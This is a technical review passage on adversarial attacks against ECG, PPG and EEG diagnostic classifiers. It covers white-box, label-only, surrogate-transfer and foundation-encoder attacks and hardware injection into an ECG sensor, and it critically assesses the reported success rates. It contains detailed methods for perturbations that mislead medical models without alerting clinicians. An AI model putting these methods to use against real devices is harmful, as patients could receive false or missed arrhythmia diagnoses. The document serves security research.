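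The ramp is more of a problem because a steady ramp scores zero however steep it is, although Chen and colleagues write that only a constant perturbation can. At 300 samples per second, this ramp would climb 1.5 mV every second, which anyone reading the ECG would notice. The metric therefore penalizes jaggedness but does not limit slow drift.

A third metric does penalize drift, because it adds 0.01 times the squared L2 norm to the smoothness score. As printed, though, the formula is almost entirely L2. The squared norm is a sum over all 9,000 samples of a 30-second recording, while the smoothness score is an average, so the L2 part is always at least 22 times as large as the smoothness part. The mixed metric still gave visibly smoother results than L2 alone. Perhaps the code scales the two parts differently from the printed formula, or the much lower weight on distance changed how the search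 proceeded.

### A search for the smoothest perturbation that works

For the attack on stored files, Chen and colleagues minimized the sum of two terms:

$$\min_{x'} \;\; d(x'-x) \;+\; c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\Big).$$

Here $x$ is the original recording, $x'$ the altered one, $d$ one of the three metrics, $Z_i$ the logit for class $i$, $t$ the attacker's target class, and $c$ a constant that sets the relative weight of the terms. The logit term comes from Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack on images.

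Suppose a recording of AF gives logits of 3.0 for AF, 1.0 for "other", 0.5 for normal and −2.0 for noise, and the attacker wants the model to classify it as normal. The highest competing logit exceeds the target's by 2.5, so the second term is 2.5c. The search changes the signal to close this gap. Once the logit for normal exceeds the others, the term is zero, and the search only has to make the perturbation smoother.

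PGD and SAP have a fixed budget and fail if it is too small. The formula above has no budget, so the search can keep enlarging the perturbation until the output changes. A success rate near 100% is therefore not very surprising, and it means little unless people also find the altered traces acceptable. Chen and colleagues don't give an average size for their perturbations, so their rates can't be compared directly with the 74% that Han and colleagues reached within a budget of 10.

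### Nearly every targeted attack on stored recordings succeeded

The target was a convolutional network from the PhysioNet 2017 competition. Andreotti, Carr and colleagues describe it in *Comparing Feature-Based Classifiers and Convolutional Neural Networks to Detect Arrhythmia* and have made it public. Its final F1 score in the competition was 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the winners. Andreotti and colleagues scaled every recording to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 before input to the network, so a perturbation computed on that input is in units of the recording's standard deviation, not microvolts.

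Chen and colleagues attacked only the 6,081 recordings, out of 8,528 in the public dataset, that the network had classified correctly. These included 447 of the roughly 750 AF recordings, so the network missed about 40% of AF recordings even without an attack. The success rates below don't count those misses.

From the 6,081 recordings, they took 360 each of normal rhythm, AF and other rhythm, and 220 of noise. They tried to make the model assign each recording to each of the three wrong classes, which gives 12 source-target combinations and 3,900 attacks per metric. One attack failed with the smoothness metric, none with the mixed metric, and 31 with L2. Most of the L2 failures were attempts to turn "other" into normal (95.0% success) or AF into normal (97.2%).

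Unlike Han and colleagues, Chen and colleagues report separately how often an attack changed the classification from AF to "normal". The smoothness attack did so for all 360 recordings, though with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

### What the human tests measured

Chen and colleagues recruited 57 people without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each set they judged contained an original ECG and two attacked versions made with different metrics, and they chose the version closer to the original. Five people judged each set, and each of the three comparisons had 600 sets, for a total of 9,000 judgements.

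| Comparison | Majority for the first metric | Majority for the second metric |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness against L2 | 81% | 19% |
| Mixed against L2 | 84% | 16% |
| Smoothness against mixed | 60% | 40% |

The percentages are shares of the 600 sets, each decided by majority vote. In 59% of sets, at least four of the five raters preferred the smoothness version to the L2 version. This preference makes sense, because Chen and colleagues observed that L2 perturbations add rows of small peaks that are almost impossible in a real heart rhythm. But the raters only compared one attack with another, so they could have found both versions plainly different from the original and still picked the smoother one.

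The test with cardiologists is more informative about whether the attacks preserve the diagnosis. Three cardiologists each labelled 48 traces, made up of 12 originals and three attacked versions of each, one for each metric. In all 108 judgements of attacked traces, the cardiologist gave the same diagnosis as they gave the original. One cardiologist read an AF original as "other" and gave its attacked versions the same label.

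Twelve originals is a small sample, however. If perturbations changed a cardiologist's reading on 22% of all such recordings, a random sample of 12 would still show no change about one time in twenty. The 12 were probably also easier than average, because the network had classified all of them correctly. Even experts often disagree on hard recordings. In *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording*, Clifford, Liu and colleagues had eight experts relabel the 1,129 competition recordings on which the best algorithms disagreed most. The experts' agreement was 0.245, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A small perturbation is most likely to change a cardiologist's reading on recordings like these, and the attack dataset probably contains few of them.

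Nobody asked the cardiologists whether someone had tampered with a trace, but they commented on possible instrument noise, which suggests that they saw some of the perturbations. Most of the changes lay in the low stretches between peaks, while the cardiologists based their diagnosis on the intervals from peak to peak. They labeled even the spiky L2 versions correctly. This fits the results of Han and colleagues, whose readers could often spot a perturbation that left the diagnosis unchanged. The remark about instrument noise lends some support to Chen and colleagues' conclusion that their attack works "without arousing suspicion", but a cardiologist checking for fraud might not dismiss the changes as noise.

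### A perturbation that works at any moment

A perturbation computed for one recording depends on its timing relative to the heartbeat. At 60 beats per minute and 300 samples per second, each heartbeat lasts 300 samples. If the attacker starts the perturbation 50 samples late, a bump intended for the P wave may land on the QRS complex.

Chen and colleagues solved this with expectation over transformation, a method that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed for photographed objects in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). The method looks for an input that the network misclassifies on average over a range of random changes, such as rotation, lighting and camera noise, whereas an ordinary attack considers only the unchanged input. In the original experiments, the network classified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints.

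For a live ECG, the random change is a shift in time. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log P\big(t \mid x + \operatorname{shift}_s(\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $P(t \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the network gives to the target class and $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over random shifts $s$. It isn't practical to compute this average exactly, so the attack estimates it.

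1. Take one recording of the source class, for example AF, and a starting perturbation.
2. Remove from the perturbation the frequencies that an ECG device would filter out.
3. Shift the result by random amounts, add each shifted copy to the recording and run the network.
4. Average the gradients and change the perturbation so that the target class becomes more probable across these shifts, while keeping its size within a limit.
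5. Draw new random shifts and repeat.

The perturbation's success must come from the non-linear part of the network, because the linear account from the background section can't explain it. If every sample had a fixed gradient, a bump in the perturbation would raise the output at some shifts and lower it at others. Averaged over all shifts, only a constant offset would change the output, and the filter removes offsets. A convolutional network can respond to a pattern wherever it occurs, so the perturbation probably adds shapes that the network associates with the target class.

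Clifford and colleagues report that many of the dataset's recordings are upside down because users could hold the device either way round. A perturbation that relied on pushing particular waves up or down should therefore fail on many of these inverted recordings.

### Success on other people's recordings

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) defines a universal perturbation as a single perturbation, computed from a set of training examples, that misleads the model on new inputs. Chen and colleagues use the term slightly differently. They computed each perturbation from one recording and hoped it would also work on others of the same class. They made ten for each combination of source and target, or 120 in all.

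They then applied every perturbation to 100 randomly chosen recordings of its source class, at 200 random shifts. Before adding a perturbation to a recording, they passed it through one of two filters. One was the idealized filter used in the optimization, which removes everything below 0.05 Hz and at the mains frequencies of 50 and 60 Hz. The other combined two common filters for the same bands. The table gives the average success rates with the common filters.

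| True class | Output AF | Output normal | Output other | Output noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF | – | 99.96% | 99.86% | 100% |
| Normal | 100% | – | 100% | 99.75% |
| Other | 100% | 99.73% | – | 100% |
| Noise | 100% | 97.45% | 98.76% | – |

The idealized filter changed these figures by at most 0.2 percentage points. The rate was lowest for turning noise into "normal", perhaps because noisy recordings have little in common with one another.

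The reused perturbations came from someone else's ECG and were added at a random moment, yet they succeeded more often than some tailored attacks. They turned "other" into normal in 99.73% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the L2 attack, which was computed separately for each recording. At equal size, a reused perturbation should do worse than a tailored one, so the reused ones were probably larger. Chen and colleagues say they set the size limit high enough for the attack to work at most time positions and on other people's signals, but they don't state its value. A larger size would also fit the finding by Athalye and colleagues that an attack generally needs a larger perturbation to withstand a wider range of transformations.

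Later work suggests that small universal perturbations are hard to make. *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) reports that universal attacks limited to 10 µV are ineffective because heartbeats vary so much between patients. The two results are compatible if the perturbations in *ECGadv* were well above 10 µV, but someone reading the ECG might then notice them. The raters and cardiologists saw only perturbations made for stored files, and Chen and colleagues report no human test of the reusable ones. It is therefore unclear whether the reusable perturbations leave the correct diagnosis intact. If a perturbation is large enough to make a normal trace resemble AF, a cardiologist might reasonably call it AF too.

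The perturbations also resisted filtering only in a test with a weak filter. Its cut-off of 0.05 Hz removes little more than the constant offset and one very slow wave from a 30-second recording. The AliveCor device that recorded the dataset filters much more strictly, keeping only frequencies from 0.5 to 40 Hz. That filter would weaken or remove any ripple that repeats faster than every 25 ms, but a perturbation added in software can contain such ripples. Chen and colleagues did not test a filter like AliveCor's, so we can't tell how much their perturbations depend on the higher frequencies.

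All the injections were simulations that added numbers to stored recordings. Attacks are harder on real hardware. When Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) injected perturbations into sensor readings in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, they changed the diagnosis in only 3 to 5 of 40 attempts, though they used a different attack and classifier. Chen and colleagues also tested each perturbation only on the network for which they had computed it, with recordings from a single dataset, so success on other patients' recordings doesn't imply success on another manufacturer's model.

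### Shorter attacks usually fail more often

A perturbation that runs for the full 30 seconds gives the victim more time to notice it. Chen and colleagues therefore also computed perturbations that last 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 seconds. For most combinations of classes, the success rate fell steeply as the perturbation became shorter.

It fell slowly or hardly at all when the target was "other". This class covers every abnormal rhythm except AF, so the network probably assigns a wide variety of signals to it. The drop was also smaller for AF than for the remaining targets. Chen and colleagues suggest that a recording counts as AF if any part of it shows AF, so a few altered seconds can be enough.

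By the same logic, hiding AF should be harder than faking it. An attacker can cause a false alarm by imitating AF only briefly, but has to cover up every stretch of AF in the recording to get a "normal" output. Missed AF is the more dangerous error, and causing it would then require interference for nearly the whole measurement.

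## Attacks without access to the model's internals

The attacks described so far all needed the network's weights. A company that sells an ECG classifier normally keeps its weights private, and a customer may see only a one-word label for each recording, such as "normal". An attacker can still find a perturbation using only these labels, though the search takes thousands of queries. An attacker can avoid these queries by computing the perturbation on a different model and relying on it to transfer to the target classifier.

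### HopSkipJump: a search guided only by labels

PGD starts at the original recording and moves away from it. This doesn't work when the attacker sees only the model's labels, because nearly every small change leaves the label at "AF" and the attacker can't tell which changes came closest to altering it. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) instead starts with a signal that the network already labels as the attacker wants, however different it looks from the original, and moves it closer to the original while keeping that label.

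Suppose the attacker wants a recording of AF, $x$, to come out as "normal".

1. Take any recording that the network labels "normal" as the starting signal $\tilde{x}$. (If any wrong label will do, the attacker can instead mix random noise into $x$ until the label changes.)
2. Blend the two signals as $\alpha x + (1-\alpha)\tilde{x}$ and find the point where the label flips. If an equal blend is still "normal", try three quarters of $x$, otherwise one quarter, and keep halving the interval. Keep the last blend with the label "normal".
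3. Add $B$ tiny random changes $u_1, \dots, u_B$ to this blend, one at a time, and query the label each time. Set $\phi_b = +1$ if the label is still "normal" and $-1$ if not. The average $\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \phi_b u_b$ points roughly in the direction that makes "normal" more probable.
4. Move the signal in that direction. In round $t$, the first step to try is the current distance from $x$ divided by $\sqrt{t}$. Halve the step until the label is "normal".
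5. Go back to step 2 with the new signal.

Step 4 moves the signal away from the boundary between the two labels so the next bisection can bring it closer to the original.

Bisection is cheap. With the stopping rule that Jianbo Chen and colleagues recommend, it takes 20 queries for a recording of 9,000 samples. Most of the cost comes from estimating the direction. If the boundary is nearly flat at this scale and $B$ is much smaller than the number of samples $n$, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

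$$\sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi n}}.$$

With 100 queries and a recording of 9,000 samples, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is 0.084. The estimate is therefore about 85° off, and a useless one would be 90° off. Reducing the angle to 60° would take about 4,700 queries. The attack instead uses rough estimates over many rounds, testing $100\sqrt{t}$ random changes in round $t$. For a recording of this length, a limit of 2,500 queries allows about ten rounds, and 15,000 allows about 35.

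On CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 numbers each), the untargeted version of HopSkipJump reached a median L2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries to one network, compared with 2.78 for Boundary Attack, an older label-only method. On ImageNet photographs (about 150,000 numbers each), HopSkipJump had not converged after 25,000 queries. An ECG of 9,000 samples is between these two in size.

### Thousands of queries to an ECG network

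Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models*, ran HopSkipJump against a rhythm classifier that Hannun and colleagues published in 2019. Nemoto's team trained the classifier on PhysioNet 2017, where it reached about 91% accuracy. For each query limit, they drew random pairs of recordings that the classifier labeled differently, and used one as the original and the other as the attack's starting signal.

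| Query limit | Pairs | Mean L2 distance | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88 | 53.3 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 97 | 53.3 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 43.9 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 15,000 | 92 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

The table does not include a success rate, which would be meaningless on its own. HopSkipJump starts with a signal that has the wrong label and keeps that label throughout, so every run would count as a success. The important measure is how close the signal gets to the original, and Nemoto and colleagues set no distance below which an attack counts as successful.

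They also give no unit. If the network received 9,000 samples scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the median of 19.7 would correspond to a typical change of 0.21 standard deviations per sample, and the minimum of 1.7 to 0.02. The typical ECG in that dataset might have a standard deviation of around 0.2 mV (a rough guess from the usual wave heights), so these changes would be about 40 µV and 4 µV. Only the smaller would fit within the 10 µV that Han and colleagues allowed.

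Nemoto and colleagues judged the traces by eye, without clinicians. They found the closest examples practically indistinguishable from the originals, but the median examples at 2,500 and 5,000 queries had noticeable perturbations in a side-by-side comparison. At the higher query limits, they thought a reader might dismiss the median perturbation as ordinary noise. Their conclusion that an attacker with thousands of queries can make an indistinguishable ECG is therefore based on the closest examples, which probably started near a boundary between two labels. The closest example changed the model's classification of a recording from "too noisy" to "normal", and the labels in the "too noisy" class are doubtful.

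### A smoother version that physicians checked

*Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier* (Lam, Quan and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence on the diagnosis. They adapted Boundary Attack, which also starts from a recording of the target class but doesn't estimate a gradient. It makes a random sideways move, then a small move towards the original, and keeps the result only if the model still gives the target label. Raw noise left the ECG jagged, so they smoothed each random move with a window of 41 samples, about 137 ms.

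Lam and colleagues tested both attacks on the same public network that *ECGadv* had attacked with full access to its weights. They made 120 pairs, ten for each combination of original and target class, and ran both attacks on every pair.

| Attack | Average L2 distance | Average smoothness score (lower is smoother) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ECGadv*, with the weights | 28.5 | 0.0204 | – |
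| Smoothed Boundary Attack, labels only | 10.9 | 0.0171 | 31,564 |

The label-only attack did better than the white-box attack despite using less information. Anyone with the model's weights can also run the label-only attack, so a well-run white-box attack can't do worse. The comparison mostly suggests that the *ECGadv* search stopped well short of the smallest perturbation.

Two physicians, who had classified all the original recordings correctly, then classified the altered ones. Lam and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the network gave the target label and the physician still gave the original one. By that measure, 118 of 120 attacks (98.3%) succeeded. Since this attack, too, always ends with the target label, the figure measures how often the physicians still gave the original label. It can be compared with the 98.6% from the clinicians of Han and colleagues, but not with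 their 74% attack success rate. Both failures came from attempts to turn recordings labelled "other" into ones the network labelled as noise, perhaps because too much of the noisy starting signal remained.

The perturbations sometimes altered features that cardiologists use for diagnosis. In one published example, the attack made the P waves of a normal rhythm much harder to identify, and in another it altered the abnormal P wave that marks an early beat. The physicians still read both correctly. If the standard deviation is 0.2 mV, the average distance of 10.9 would mean a typical change of about 23 µV, so these changes are easier to see than the nearly invisible ones made by the smooth white-box attack.

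### Query limits

When Jianbo Chen and colleagues wrote their paper, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, enough to send 15,000 queries in just over eight minutes. An ECG service could set a lower limit, since a patient might send only a few recordings a day. Thousands of near-copies of one trace would also be obvious to anyone who looked. Nemoto and colleagues suggest limits per patient or per user, but warn that an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts, and that strict limits or fees could keep out patients who need the service.

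### Attacks through a surrogate model

A query limit doesn't stop an attacker who computes the perturbation on a substitute model without querying the victim. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls the substitute the *surrogate* and the victim the *target*. The perturbation transfers to the target to the extent that both models respond to the same features of the signal.

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate on the target model's outputs, and more than 84% of the adversarial inputs they made with it misled the target, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025). An attacker can also train the surrogate on separate labeled data, without querying the target. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that in both cases the surrogate's training data must closely resemble the target's. Such data is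 easy to get for many ECG models, because researchers train them on the same few public datasets. A model trained on a manufacturer's own recordings is probably harder to attack this way. Transfer also depends on how the perturbation is designed, and the section on imitating a heart attack gives transfer figures for universal perturbations.

### A gradient attack on a model that has no gradient

*Beyond Input Stability* (2026), a preprint on ECG classifiers small enough to run inside a wearable, reports a transfer attack on a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree classifies a heartbeat using a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a measurement exceeds some threshold, and the forest combines the trees' results. The researchers measured the forest's recall, the share of abnormal beats it detected, on 87,906 heartbeats from MIT-BIH.

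| Condition | Arrhythmia recall | Abnormal beats missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.2% | 38 |
| FGSM | 50.9% | 491 |
| Transfer from a surrogate | 45.3% | 547 |

The FGSM row is puzzling because FGSM needs the gradient of the loss, and a forest doesn't have a useful one. A small change to the input leaves the output exactly the same unless it crosses one of the forest's thresholds, which makes the output jump. The gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and the attacker can't use its sign to choose how to change the input.

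So the gradient must have come from somewhere else. The experimenters may have computed it on a neural network trained for the same task, replaced the trees' hard thresholds with smooth ones, or nudged the inputs by finite amounts and watched the votes. The abstract mentions a surrogate only for the transfer attack. If the FGSM perturbation also came from another model, both rows describe transfer, and neither shows how the forest would fare against an attacker who used its actual structure. The order of the results points the same way, since a strong attack with full access should do at least as much damage as a transferred one of the same size. (HopSkipJump would avoid the problem, as it needs only labels. The same holds for networks without usable gradients.)

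The abstract also doesn't give the perturbation size, so the drop in recall can't be compared with the ECG results at 10 µV. The drop does support the preprint's narrower conclusion that hiding a model's details is not a sufficient defence.

The preprint also tested whether simple checks that a single signal looks physiologically normal could detect another kind of attack, which smooths the signal's amplitude. The checks' AUC, the probability that a check ranks a random attacked beat as more suspicious than a random clean one, ranged from 0.274 to 0.553. Reversing the check that scored 0.274 would give an AUC of 0.726, well above chance (0.5), although the preprint describes the whole range as near chance. Perhaps the smoothed beats looked cleaner than real ones. A defender could try flagging beats that look too clean, though an attacker who knew of the check could adapt.

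### When many private models share a public encoder

Building a surrogate is even easier when anyone can download part of the target model. Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a huge collection of recordings. Its encoder turns each recording into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the developer adds a small classifier on top. The developer can keep the encoder fixed and train only one linear layer, which is called *linear probing*, or adjust the encoder's weights as well, which is called *full fine-tuning*.

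Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, used electroencephalograms (EEG), recordings of the brain's electrical activity, to test what this means for security. Their attacker has the public encoder and a few labelled recordings for the same task, but never queries the private model or sees its weights or outputs.

The attacker can't use the private classifier, so the method builds a stand-in from the labelled examples. It runs 20 recordings of each class through the encoder and averages their embeddings into a prototype $p_c$ for each class $c$. A new recording with embedding $z(x)$ then gets the scores and the loss

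$$s_c(x) = \cos\big(z(x), p_c\big), \qquad L(x,y) = -\log \frac{e^{s_y(x)}}{\sum_c e^{s_c(x)}}.$$

One FGSM step through the encoder raises this loss, which makes the embedding less like its own class and more like the others.

Before computing the prototypes, the method rescales the embeddings. Recordings of the same class vary much more along some directions than others, and the directions with the most variation would otherwise dominate the comparison. Dividing by the measured spread would correct this, but 20 examples per class are too few to measure the spread well. Cong and colleagues therefore first move each variance 40% of the way to the average, so that variances of 9 and 1 become 7.4 and 2.6.

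They attacked models for imagined movement, emotion and epileptic seizures, with a budget of 0.1 standard deviations per sample. Across 36 combinations of task, general-purpose encoder, training method and test design, balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) fell from 60.4% to 37.5%. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) developed an earlier approach for images in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. It distorts the embedding as much as possible, regardless of the task, and lowered the EEG models' balanced accuracy by only 5.9 points.

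The success rates below are shares of the recordings that the private model had classified correctly.

| Attack | Private models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | all | 7.6% |
| Task-agnostic attack | all | 22.3% |
| SW-ProxyCE | all | 43.7% |
| SW-ProxyCE | linear probing | 59.9% |
| SW-ProxyCE | full fine-tuning | 27.5% |

Fine-tuning moves the private encoder away from the public one, and by these averages it halves the risk. But among fine-tuned models tested on people whose recordings had also been in the training data, the attack success rate ranged from about 5% to 91%.

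In the main experiments, the labelled examples came from the same dataset as the private model's training data, which favours the attacker. Cong and colleagues therefore repeated the imagined-movement attack with 74 examples per class from one person in a different dataset, recorded on different equipment. Balanced accuracy still fell by 16.7 points on average.

### The missing test on ECG and PPG encoders

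No published study appears to have run this attack on an ECG or PPG foundation model as of December 2026. The closest experiments are in three 2026 papers, none of which computes a perturbation to cause a wrong diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) examines whether an attacker can find out that a person's recordings were in the training data. *TRACE* (2026) tests ECGFounder, a public ECG encoder, with random noise, baseline drift and missing leads. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) examines how far ECG encoders rely on traces of the recording device.

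The conditions for the attack exist. In *BenchECG and xECG*, Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025) adapted each of several public ECG encoders to tasks that included arrhythmia detection, AF detection from PPG and prediction of death. A weakness in one encoder could therefore affect both a rhythm classifier and a risk score. For PPG, *PPG-Distill* (2025) lists two encoders with open weights, PaPaGei and Pulse-PPG, while Apple's encoder, trained on data from more than 140,000 watch users, is closed.

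It is hard to predict how well the EEG result would carry over. Many of the EEG models were inaccurate even before the attack. Linear probes classifying four kinds of imagined movement were 41% to 50% accurate on new people, compared with 25% for guessing, and a model with such low accuracy has many recordings close to a decision boundary. ECG rhythm classifiers are far more accurate, which may make them harder to mislead. But accuracy did not reliably protect the EEG models. One fine-tuned emotion model fell from 86% to 45% accuracy under attack, although random noise alone reduced it to 71%.

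The risk would also depend heavily on how developers adapt the encoder. Linear probing is the leading way to compare ECG encoders, according to *MS-ECG-FM* (2026), but developers have good reason to use fine-tuning in a finished product. In *Towards Automated Diagnosis of Inherited Arrhythmias* (2026), four public ECG encoders reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.85 with linear probing and 0.89 to 0.91 with fine-tuning. If ECG behaves like EEG, fine-tuning would also be safer. Testing this would take little more than a public encoder and 20 labelled recordings per class, and PTB-XL alone contains 21,799 recordings.

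## Injecting a perturbation into an ECG sensor

The attacks described so far change numbers in a stored recording. To disturb a live measurement, an attacker has to add a voltage before the device digitizes the signal, and the perturbation must still work after passing through the device's electronics and signal processing. Ono and colleagues tried this on a volunteer with an electrode on the chest. In each two-minute trial, only 3 to 5 of 40 attempts produced the intended wrong label, although the same perturbations had succeeded on more than half of the heartbeats in software.

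### A false pulse from radio interference

Researchers already knew that the wires of a heart device can act as antennas, which lets an outsider alter its readings. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) connected an ECG machine to a patient simulator, a box that generates artificial heart signals. They set the simulator to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart pumps almost no blood. When they transmitted a waveform that imitated a regular heartbeat, the ECG machine showed a pulse of 66 beats per minute.

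The conditions favored the attacker because two of the machine's leads were disconnected and lay within 5 cm of the antenna. In tests of implanted devices in open air, a pacemaker and three defibrillators stopped pacing with the transmitter 0.7 to 1.6 m away. None stopped when the device and its leads were under salt water, which conducts electricity somewhat like the body. With only the tips of the leads in the water, the attack worked at up to 5 cm.

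These devices contained no neural network, and the injected signal worked by overpowering the real one. An adversarial perturbation has to be weaker than the heartbeat and arrive in roughly the computed shape, which makes it much harder to transmit. *ECGadv* proposed radio interference for its live attack, but its researchers had no patient simulator to test it on.

### A classifier that reads one heartbeat at a time

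The networks that Han and colleagues and *ECGadv* attacked give one label to a whole recording. Ono and colleagues chose a classifier that labels each heartbeat separately, which they thought better suited to all-day monitoring. Its software first keeps only frequencies from 0.5 to 50 Hz. It then finds the heartbeats, cuts the ECG into one piece per beat, and rescales each piece so that its values run from 0 to 1. A convolutional network assigns the piece to one of five classes:

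- N: normal beats
- S: early beats that start above the ventricles
- V: early beats that start in the ventricles
- F: a fusion of a normal and a ventricular beat
- Q: paced or unclassifiable beats

The network learned from MIT-BIH and classified 93.4% of beats correctly on a test set with 100 beats of each class.

If a perturbation is too tall, the software that cuts the signal into beats may detect it as a heartbeat and cut in the wrong places. The network then makes errors, but they may not be the ones the attacker wanted.

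### How the team computed an "adversarial beat"

An adversarial beat is a waveform shorter than a heartbeat, which the attacker adds once to every beat that the network should misread. It has to work on any beat and at any position within the beat. Ono and colleagues used the same method of averaging over random time shifts as *ECGadv*, but they also averaged over all the heartbeats in the training data, whereas *ECGadv* started from a single recording. In slightly simplified notation, they looked for the waveform $a$ that solves

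$$\max_{a}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{b,s}\Big[\log P\big(t \mid b + \operatorname{shift}_s(a)\big)\Big] \;-\; \lambda \sum_{f} M(f)\,\lvert \hat a(f)\rvert .$$

Here $b$ is a heartbeat from the training set, $s$ is a random shift and $t$ is the target class. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, penalizes waveforms that rely on frequencies the classifier's filter removes, since those frequencies would never reach the network. In this term, $\hat a(f)$ is the strength of the waveform at frequency $f$, and $M(f)$ is 1 for frequencies that the filter removes and 0 for the rest.

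The formula doesn't limit the waveform's height, so a second procedure caps it. The procedure starts with a cap equal to the full height of a heartbeat, lowers it by a tenth and recomputes the waveform. If the success rate stays above a chosen threshold, it lowers the cap again. Otherwise, it returns to the previous cap and halves the step. It stops after five failures in a row.

| Target class | Height of the perturbation, as a share of the beat's height | Success in software |
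|---|---|---|
| S | 0.19 | 65.4% |
| V | 0.40 | 56.2% |

The threshold for S was 65%, so the 65.4% partly reflects the researchers' choice. A taller waveform would presumably have succeeded more often. For V they had to lower the threshold, because the search couldn't reach the original one with a waveform of reasonable height.

Both perturbations are large. If a heartbeat spans about 1 mV from its lowest to its highest point, they are roughly 190 and 400 µV tall, or 19 and 40 times the 10 µV that Han and colleagues allowed. The smaller one is as tall as a typical P wave. Ono and colleagues concede that a specialist who looked at the trace would become suspicious, and they didn't ask clinicians whether the diagnosis stayed the same. The experiment therefore tests whether a perturbation can get through the hardware, but provides little evidence about whether it could do so unnoticed.

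### What happened on the hardware

The team added the perturbation through a wire, at a point between the sensor's amplifier and the converter that digitizes the signal. Their equipment monitored the volunteer's heartbeat for a few seconds, estimated the rhythm and height of the beats, and then injected the precomputed waveform in the same rhythm, scaled to fit. The volunteer had no heart disease, so every beat should have been classified as normal. Each trial lasted two minutes and included 40 injections, so most beats received no perturbation. The table gives the average number of beats per trial over ten trials of each kind.

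| Perturbation | N | S | V | F or Q | All beats | Share labelled abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138.6 | 11.6 | 0 | 0 | 150.2 | 8% |
| Aimed at S | 124.2 | 16.4 | 0 | 0 | 140.6 | 12% |
| Aimed at V | 112.6 | 44.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 161.1 | 30% |

In Ono and colleagues' experiment, the perturbation aimed at S produced 4.8 more S beats in 40 attempts (12%) than the trials without injection. The one aimed at V produced 3.1 more V beats (8%).

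The S result is the less certain of the two, because the network mislabelled an average of 11.6 beats as S even without an attack. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, as counts of rare events usually do, an average increase of 4.8 over ten trials is nearly three standard deviations above zero, so it is probably real. But the published averages don't show how much the trials differed, and a slightly loose electrode in a few of them could have caused a similar increase.

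The perturbation aimed at V added about 33 beats per trial to S, the wrong abnormal class. In total, it produced 37 more abnormal labels per trial than no perturbation did, close to one per injection. Some of these labels may be for heartbeats that never happened, since the software counted 11 more beats per trial than without an attack, though the volunteer's heart may also have beaten faster. The headline figure of "3 to 5 of 40" measures how well the attackers controlled the label, and it greatly understates how badly the larger perturbation disrupted the classifier.

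### Why the intended label appeared so rarely

Part of the gap between the software and hardware results comes from the beats included in each test. The software test used equal numbers of all five classes, so a fifth of the beats already belonged to the target class. If the success rate includes those beats and the network still labelled all of them correctly, the perturbations changed only about 57% of the other beats to S and 45% to V. The volunteer in the hardware test had only normal beats, which may be harder or easier to change than average.

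Of the physical causes, Ono and colleagues suspect timing. Their equipment timed the perturbations using the average interval between beats over five seconds, but the interval varies. At 75 beats per minute, it is 800 ms. If the heart slows by 5% just after the equipment has measured it, each perturbation arrives 40 ms earlier relative to its beat than the one before, and the sixth is 240 ms early, almost a third of a beat. The training covered shifts within a heartbeat, but apparently not a perturbation split by the cut between two beats, with only half of it in each piece. The equipment also stretched the waveform to match the average interval, so an error in the interval distorts the waveform's shape.

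A perturbation that lands on the tall R peak causes the software to shrink the rest of the beat when it rescales the signal. If a beat has a peak of 1 and a T wave of 0.3, adding a perturbation of 0.4 to the peak makes the beat 1.4 tall. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 then shrinks the T wave to 0.21 and the perturbation to 0.29. The training formula adds the perturbation to beats that are already scaled and does not rescale them afterward. The equipment must also estimate the signal's height to choose its gain, which adds further error. If the injected perturbation is too small, it loses its effect, and if it is too large, it interferes with finding the beats.

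Filtering probably mattered less here than it would in a real attack. The perturbation entered the signal after the sensor's analogue filter, so it only had to pass the filter in the classifier's software, which the search had optimised it to do. Interference that enters at the electrodes would have to pass both. When Foo Kune and colleagues used high-frequency transmissions to induce more than 10 mV in the ECG leads, about ten times the heart's own signal, the analogue filter kept any of it from appearing on the machine.

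Noise from the electrode and electronics will have blurred the waveform somewhat, but the unfamiliar heartbeats probably mattered more, since the volunteer was a new person on different equipment. The perturbations came from MIT-BIH, which contains only 47 people, and the team seems to have divided the data by heartbeat, not by patient. If so, the software test used beats from people whose other beats had been used to create the perturbation.

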